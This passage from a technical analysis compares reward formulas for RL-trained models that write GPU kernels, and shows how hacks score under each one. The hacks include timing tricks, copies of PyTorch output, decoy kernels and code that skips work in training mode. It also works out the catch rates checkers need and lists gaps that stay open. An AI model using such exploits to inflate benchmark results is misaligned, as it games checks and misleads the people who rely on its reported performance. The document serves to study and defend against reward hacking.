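Here c is 1 if the output is correct, s is the speedup, and v is 1 if both a rule-based check and a language model accept the program as genuine Triton. Updates to the plan count for a tenth as much as updates to the code.

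The reasoning is that code shouldn't lose reward for faithfully carrying out a slow plan. But a good plan gets no reward if the code contains an indexing error, because wrong output makes both rewards zero.

With the split reward, the model solved 78% of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks within ten attempts. The best of six single rewards put 90% of its weight on correctness and reached 75%. The weight on plan updates made a larger difference. The model solved 72% of the tasks when plan updates had no weight, and 71% when they had the same weight as code updates.

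### Rewards when every hack gets through

The first table assumes that the copy and the timing hack contain whatever decoys they need to pass each project's checks.

| Program | Kevin | AutoTriton | CUDA-L1 | TritonRL (plan / code) | Dr. Kernel | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, wrong output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Copy, 1.0 | 1.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
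| Custom ReLU, 1.02 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 / 1 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Honest, 0.6 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 1 | 2.60 | 1 |
| Honest, 1.3 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 / 1 | 3.30 | 2 |
| Honest, 10 | 10.30 | 1 | 10.00 | 2.00 / 1 | 5.00 | 3 |
| Timing hack, 18 | 18.30 | 1 | 18.00 | 2.00 / 1 | 5.00 | 3 |

The timing hack scores higher than the honest kernel with a tenfold speedup only under Kevin's and CUDA-L1's uncapped formulas. But it scores higher than the honest kernel with a 1.3-fold speedup under every formula except AutoTriton's.

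Dr. Kernel's reward of 5.00 for the hack depends on which kernels do the hidden work. If PyTorch's kernels did that work and the model's own kernel took almost no time, the profiling ratio would fall to nearly 0 and the reward to about 4.00. That is less than the reward for the tenfold speedup but still more than the 3.30 for the ordinary honest kernel.

The copy outranks the slow honest kernel under Kevin's formula, CUDA-L1's formula and TritonRL's plan reward, and ties with it under AutoTriton's and CUDA Agent's formulas. Only Dr. Kernel's profiling ratio ranks the honest kernel higher.

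The custom ReLU never earns more than the honest fused kernel, which has a speedup of 1.3, but it is easier to write. If the ReLU version works 80% of the time, the fused kernel must work more than 80% of the time to earn more on average under AutoTriton, 66% under Kevin, 63% under CUDA-L1, 53% under CUDA Agent or 49% under Dr. Kernel. The formulas therefore differ more in the risks they encourage than their ranking of finished programs suggests.

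### Rewards when the checks catch everything

Now suppose each project detects every breach of its own rules and gives it zero. Only three programs are affected.

| Program | Kevin | AutoTriton | CUDA-L1 | TritonRL | Dr. Kernel | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 1.00 (allowed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Custom ReLU | 0 | 1 (allowed) | 1.02 (allowed) | 0 | 2.04 (allowed) | 0 |
| Timing hack | 0 | 1 (no timer to fool) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

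No detected hack now scores higher than a correct kernel. But under CUDA Agent's formula, a hack given zero would still score higher than an honest failure, which gets −1. In practice, Dai and colleagues make forbidden calls fail at run time, so a program that depends on one would presumably fail the correctness test and also get −1.

The projects differ most in how they treat the custom ReLU. Under CUDA Agent's rules, the same program would earn a reward of 1 if it called cuDNN directly for the convolution. Dr. Kernel allows the custom ReLU but never trains on it.

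That disagreement greatly affects reported results. With ten attempts per task, AutoTriton solved 94% of Level 2 tasks when *TritonRL* checked only for a Triton kernel and correct output. It solved 1% when the full check also rejected programs that left core operations to PyTorch. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 81% to 15%, and TritonRL's own model from 77% to 23%. The full check also catches decoys and hardcoded answers, so partial fusion may not explain the whole drop, but *TritonRL* names it as one of the two main reasons that models do poorly on these tasks.

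A timing hack can be countered by repairing the timer as well as by detecting the hack. With CUDA-L1's repaired timer, the reward of a program that really matches PyTorch's speed falls from 18.00 to 1.00, and nobody has to judge whether the model meant to cheat.

Some exploits need both kinds of repair. Liu and colleagues show a program that checked whether it was in PyTorch's training mode, the default. If so, it skipped its Triton kernel and the real computation, which made it look fast. Their system now times every program in both training and evaluation mode and records which kernels run. It rejects a program that "executes no Triton kernel in either mode". Read literally, this rule would allow a program that runs its kernel in only one mode.

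### What a doubling of speed is worth

The speed terms differ in how they reward the same improvement at different starting speeds. This table shows how much each term raises the reward when a correct kernel becomes twice as fast.

| Speedup before and after | Raw | log₂ | Capped at 3 | CUDA Agent's steps | *AMDKernelVault* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
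| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 8 to 16 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw speedup gives the most extra reward to kernels that are already very fast. A capped speedup gives the same reward as the raw speedup up to the cap, and no extra reward beyond it. The stepped formula gives all its reward for speed within a narrow range around the two baselines, so a kernel that improves from half of PyTorch's speed to matching it earns no extra reward.

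The last column squares the logarithm, so going from a speedup of 2 to 4 adds three times as much reward as going from 1 to 2. It assumes that kernels slower than PyTorch get no speed reward, since the published formula covers only speedups of at least 1. The squared term is almost flat near a speedup of 1, so the custom ReLU scores only 0.0003 more than the copy. That removes nearly all the reward for trivial fusion, but a real speedup of 1.3 also adds only 0.05. The reward rises fastest at a speedup of about 2.7.

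Speedups in training usually stayed below this term's cap of 4, but four of *AMDKernelVault*'s five worked examples exceed it. A transformer layer with a speedup of 9.13 and a softmax with a speedup of 5.18 both earned the maximum of 2.9. These are selected successes, not typical kernels, but they show that the cap discards differences between a model's best results.

A smooth cap raises a different problem, because its position also sets the balance between correctness and speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* subtracts 1.8 in its logistic formula, so a kernel that matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, and doubling its speed adds 0.22. If the formula subtracted 3 instead, the same kernel would score 0.27 and doubling its speed would add 0.23, so speed would matter almost as much as correctness. In the actual run, correctness on single attempts rose from 43.7% to 77.0%,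 while the average speedup over the compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. The paper attributes the small speedup gain partly to the choice of 1.8, and also notes that the later average includes harder tasks that the original model couldn't solve.

### A logarithm can rank a correct kernel below a broken one

A logarithmic reward treats slowdowns and speedups symmetrically. In base 2, halving PyTorch's speed scores −1 and doubling it scores +1, so a model that does each equally often averages 0. With raw speedup as the reward, the same model would average 1.25, more than the 1 it would get by matching PyTorch every time, so the raw reward encourages risks that the logarithm doesn't. Maximizing the average logarithm also maximizes the geometric mean speedup, which several of these projects report.

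Timing errors also affect the logarithm more evenly than the raw speedup. Measuring a speedup 5% too high adds 0.07 to its logarithm at any speed, but adds 0.05 to a raw speedup of 1 and 0.5 to a raw speedup of 10.

The problem is correct kernels that are slower than the baseline. A correct kernel with a speedup of 0.6 scores −0.74, so it ranks below broken code if broken code scores 0. In a group of eight with seven failures, GRPO gives the correct kernel an advantage of −2.65 and each failure +0.38, so training would discourage the only correct answer and encourage the seven broken ones.

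Adding a constant c for correctness helps, but only for kernels above a certain speed:

$$c + \log_2 s > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > 2^{-c}$$

With Kevin's constant of 0.3, a correct kernel would need a speedup above 0.81 to beat failed code. That threshold would fall to 0.5 with a constant of 1 and to 0.25 with a constant of 2. If the logarithm had a lower limit, every correct kernel would beat failed code as long as the constant was larger than the limit's absolute value.

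The choice of baseline also matters more for the logarithm than for the raw speedup. Switching the baseline from PyTorch's default mode to its compiler, which is 1.5 times as fast on this task, subtracts 0.58 from the log speedup of every correct kernel. This cancels if every kernel in the group is correct, but if the group also contains failures scored at 0, the honest kernel with a speedup of 1.3 drops from 0.38 to −0.21, below the failures. Its raw speedup would drop to 0.87, still above the failures.

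One project that trained on log speedup is CUDAPERF, the system in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*. It translates both C and PyTorch programs into CUDA. The part of its reward that comes from running the code is

$$R = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the code doesn't compile} \\ -2(1-q) & \text{if it passes only a share } q \text{ of the tests} \\ \operatorname{clip}(\log_2 s,\ -0.5,\ 4) - 0.5\,\text{cv} & \text{if it passes all of them} \end{cases}$$

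The term cv is the standard deviation of the run time divided by its mean, so kernels with erratic timing lose some reward.

This formula uses penalties for failure instead of a constant, and they mostly work. Code that fails every test gets −2, well below −0.5, the worst speed score for a correct kernel. But a program that passes more than 75% of the tests scores above −0.5. Each task has at least five tests, and passing four of five gives −0.4. Ignoring the timing penalty, a correct kernel with a speedup below 0.76 therefore scores lower than a program that fails one test in five. With ten tests and one failure, the correct kernel would need a speedup above 0.87 to score higher.

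The table shows the seven programs' scores under a plain logarithm, the same logarithm with a constant of 1, CUDAPERF's formula with perfectly steady timing, and *AMDKernelVault*'s squared version.

| Program | log₂ s | 1 + log₂ s | CUDAPERF | *AMDKernelVault* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, fails every test | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 0.40 |
| Copy, 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Custom ReLU, 1.02 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.40 |
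| Honest, 0.6 | −0.74 | 0.26 | −0.50 | 1.40 |
| Honest, 1.3 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| Honest, 10 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 2.90 |
| Timing hack, 18 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 2.90 |

With the plain logarithm, the copy scores no higher than broken code, so there is no reason to copy. But any added constant large enough to raise slow, genuine kernels above broken code also raises the copy above it, which makes copying worthwhile again.

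The weak spot may matter less in CUDAPERF than the formula suggests, because the baseline on its C tasks is a sequential CPU program, which a correct CUDA kernel often beats easily. The full reward also adds a score from a small neural network that rates code features such as memory access and synchronization. That score could change whether a nearly correct program ranks above a slow correct one, or widen the gap between them. The added score also makes CUDAPERF's results weak evidence about the effect of the logarithm. The paper reports speedups up to 3.32 times those of CUDA Agent on PyTorch tasks, but the two systems differ in much more than their speed terms.

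### When a cap changes the update

A cap lowers the reward for the timing hack, but its effect on training depends on the other answers in the group and on how the algorithm calculates advantages.

The first example is a group of eight with seven failures and one undetected timing hack. The hack earns 18 with raw speedup as the reward and 3 with a cap. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage is 2.65 either way, because the size of a lone success cancels out, as it did for Kevin's copies. In any group with only two different rewards, the size of the difference between them cancels out in the same way. Without the division, the cap cuts the hack's advantage from 15.75 to 2.63.

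A more varied group has three failures, two legitimate kernels with a speedup of 0.6, two more with a speedup of 1.3, and the hack. The table shows the advantages computed with the division.

| Answer | Raw | 1 + log₂ s | Capped at 3 | CUDA Agent's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output (three) | −0.47 | −0.64 | −0.89 | −1.18 |
| Honest, 0.6 (two) | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.26 | +0.17 |
| Honest, 1.3 (two) | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.47 | +0.85 |
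| Timing hack (one) | +2.64 | +2.50 | +2.25 | +1.52 |

Here, training on the raw speedup makes the faster honest kernels less likely. Capping the speedup reverses this, and so does taking its logarithm, though more weakly. The hack still has the highest advantage in every column.

The steps are the only version in the table that encourages the slow honest kernels. That has little to do with the steps themselves. CUDA Agent leaves a gap of two points between a failure and a slow correct kernel, half of its whole range. Adding Dr. Kernel's constant of 1 to the capped speedup has a similar effect and raises the advantage of the slow kernels from −0.26 to +0.09. (CUDA Agent trained with PPO, so the last column shows only what its scale would do under GRPO.)

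Several of the projects with caps also avoid the division, which makes their caps more effective. TritonRL subtracts only the group's average, while Dr. Kernel and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab subtract the average of the other answers. When only one answer in the group is a hack, the lab's cap of 3 reduces that answer's advantage from 18 to 3, before the lab applies its other clipping.

In *AMDKernelVault*, many early groups contained nearly identical rewards, and training collapsed until the team removed the division. Because CUDAPERF keeps the division, its cap at a speedup of 16 has no effect when a group contains one fast program and seven identical failures.

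### How often a checker must catch the hack

A checker that catches some hacks lowers their average reward. Let H be the reward for an undetected hack, V the reward for an honest kernel that works, and p the chance that it does work. Failures and detected hacks earn 0. The two strategies earn the same average reward when the catch rate is

$$q^* = 1 - \frac{pV}{H}$$

Below that rate, the hack earns more. The next table compares the timing hack with the honest kernel with a speedup of 1.3. For CUDA Agent, failures and detected hacks earn −1 instead of 0.

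| Reward | Catch rate needed if the honest kernel always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup, CUDA-L1 | 93% | 96% |
| Kevin | 91% | 96% |
| log₂ s | 91% | 95% |
| 1 + log₂ s | 73% | 87% |
| Speedup capped at 3 | 57% | 78% |
| TritonRL's plan reward | 35% | 68% |
| Dr. Kernel | 34% | 67% |
| CUDA Agent | 25% | 63% |

The plain logarithm offers little more protection than the raw speedup. It shrinks the hack's reward from 18 to 4.17 and the honest kernel's from 1.30 to 0.38, so the hack still earns 11 times as much. Most of the protection comes from the constant, which adds the same amount to both rewards and so narrows their ratio. Dr. Kernel's formula also adds a constant, so it needs a lower catch rate than a bare cap at 3.

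Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, CUDA-L1's checker, recognized reward hacks more than 60% of the time. At a detection rate of exactly 60%, the hack would average 7.2 under CUDA-L1's raw speedup, compared with 1.3 for the honest kernel. With a cap at 3, the hack would average 1.2, slightly less than the honest kernel. If the honest kernel worked only 80% of the time, its average would fall to 1.04, below the hack's capped average.

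These figures assume that every hack is equally likely to be detected, which is optimistic. Suppose the checker always catches the same 60% of known tricks and misses the rest. The catch rate starts at 60%, but training reinforces only the tricks that get through, so the rate falls towards zero as the model uses those tricks more often.

The calculation also compares average rewards. These don't determine the update when GRPO divides by the standard deviation and an undetected hack is the only success in its group.

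### Zero or a negative reward for a detected hack

Kevin, AutoTriton, TritonRL and Dr. Kernel give a detected hack zero, the same as an honest failure. A model with little chance of writing a correct kernel therefore gives up little reward by trying a hack, and it gains if the checker misses the hack.

A penalty changes that. If a detected hack earns −m and an ordinary failure still earns 0, the catch rate needed becomes

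$$q^* = \frac{H - pV}{H + m}$$

If the reward is capped at 3 and the honest kernel works half the time, a penalty of 1 lowers the required detection rate from 78% to 59%, just enough for a checker that catches 60% of exploits. If the reward is the raw speedup, the same penalty lowers the required rate only from 96% to 91%. Even if the honest kernel always worked, making the raw reward safe with the 60% checker would take a penalty of about 9.8.

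Such a large penalty causes trouble of its own. Consider a group with one honest kernel that has a speedup of 1.3, one detected hack and six ordinary failures. These are the advantages with GRPO's division:

| Answer | Detected hack earns 0 | Detected hack earns −1 | Detected hack earns −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest kernel | +2.65 | +2.18 | +0.70 |
| Detected hack | −0.38 | −1.79 | −2.62 |
| Ordinary failures (six) | −0.38 | −0.06 | +0.32 |

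A penalty of 1 separates the hack from the failures and keeps most of the honest kernel's advantage. A penalty of 10 cuts that advantage by almost three quarters and gives the failures a positive advantage. An uncapped false speedup causes the same distortion in the opposite direction. Without the division, the honest kernel's advantage would rise to 2.39, but each failure would also get +1.09.

False alarms lower the average reward for honest kernels, and a larger penalty lowers it further. If a checker wrongly flags one honest kernel in twenty, the average reward for a working kernel with a speedup of 1.3 is 1.24 with no penalty, 1.19 with a penalty of 1 and 0.74 with a penalty of 10. Kevin's word bans could reject a correct kernel because of a comment, so a large penalty would have suited them poorly. A small penalty with a cap seems better when the checker is reasonably accurate. Exploits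 that a repaired timer can measure correctly need no penalty.

### What the teams changed

The last table lists the main revisions and design choices, including preventive ones. "Check" covers both rules about the code and tests of its output.

| Project | Exploit or problem | Where the change was made | Change | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predibase | Returning the result of `torch.sum()` | Check | Run the program again with its kernel disabled | Kernels that only copy the answer, and partial fusion |
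| Kevin | Kernels that only compiled | Formula | Remove credit for compiling and running | Weak models still earned almost only zeros |
| Kevin | Copies, PyTorch fallbacks after an error, and partial fusion | Check | Ban certain words and PyTorch operators | PyTorch calls missing from the list, and harmless code that contains a banned word |
| Kevin | Correct output left in memory | Check | Run the generated kernel before the reference | Tasks whose output barely changes between inputs |
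| AutoTriton | Answers without a Triton kernel | Check | Require `@triton.jit` | Kernels that never run, and partial fusion |
| CUDA-L1 | Work on streams that the timer didn't watch | Timing code | Wait for the extra streams before stopping the clock | Streams missing from the timer's list |
| CUDA-L1 | Stored results and smaller problem sizes | Prompt and check | Forbid both, and have DeepSeek-R1 inspect large jumps in reward | Hacks that the checker misses or that raise the reward only slightly |
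| CUDA-L1 | Very large false speedups | Formula | Clip standardised rewards at 1.5 | Undetected hacks raise the limit |
| TritonRL | Decoy kernels and work left to PyTorch | Check | Combine code rules with a language model's judgement | Errors by the judge, and few valid kernels on Level 2 |
| *Fine-Tuning GPT-5* | Kernels that never run or do nothing useful | Check | Trace references to the kernel, then ask a second model | Unreachable branches and decoys that the second model misses |
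| Dr. Kernel | Kernels that never run | Check | Record kernel launches | Useless kernels that do run |
| Dr. Kernel | Partial fusion | Formula and choice of training data | Reward the custom kernels' share of run time, and drop answers with a low share | Many speedups below 1.2, and a higher share for slower kernels |
| CUDA Agent | Outliers and tasks that are easy to speed up | Formula | Replace the speedup with fixed steps | No extra reward beyond the last step |
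| CUDA Agent | Possible tampering with the test and timing scripts | Check | Lock the files | Timing functions that a program can replace in memory |
| Stanford's AMD project | Abnormal timing measurements | Formula | Cap the speedup at 3 and clip outliers | Partial fusion, and little reward for speed when few kernels work |
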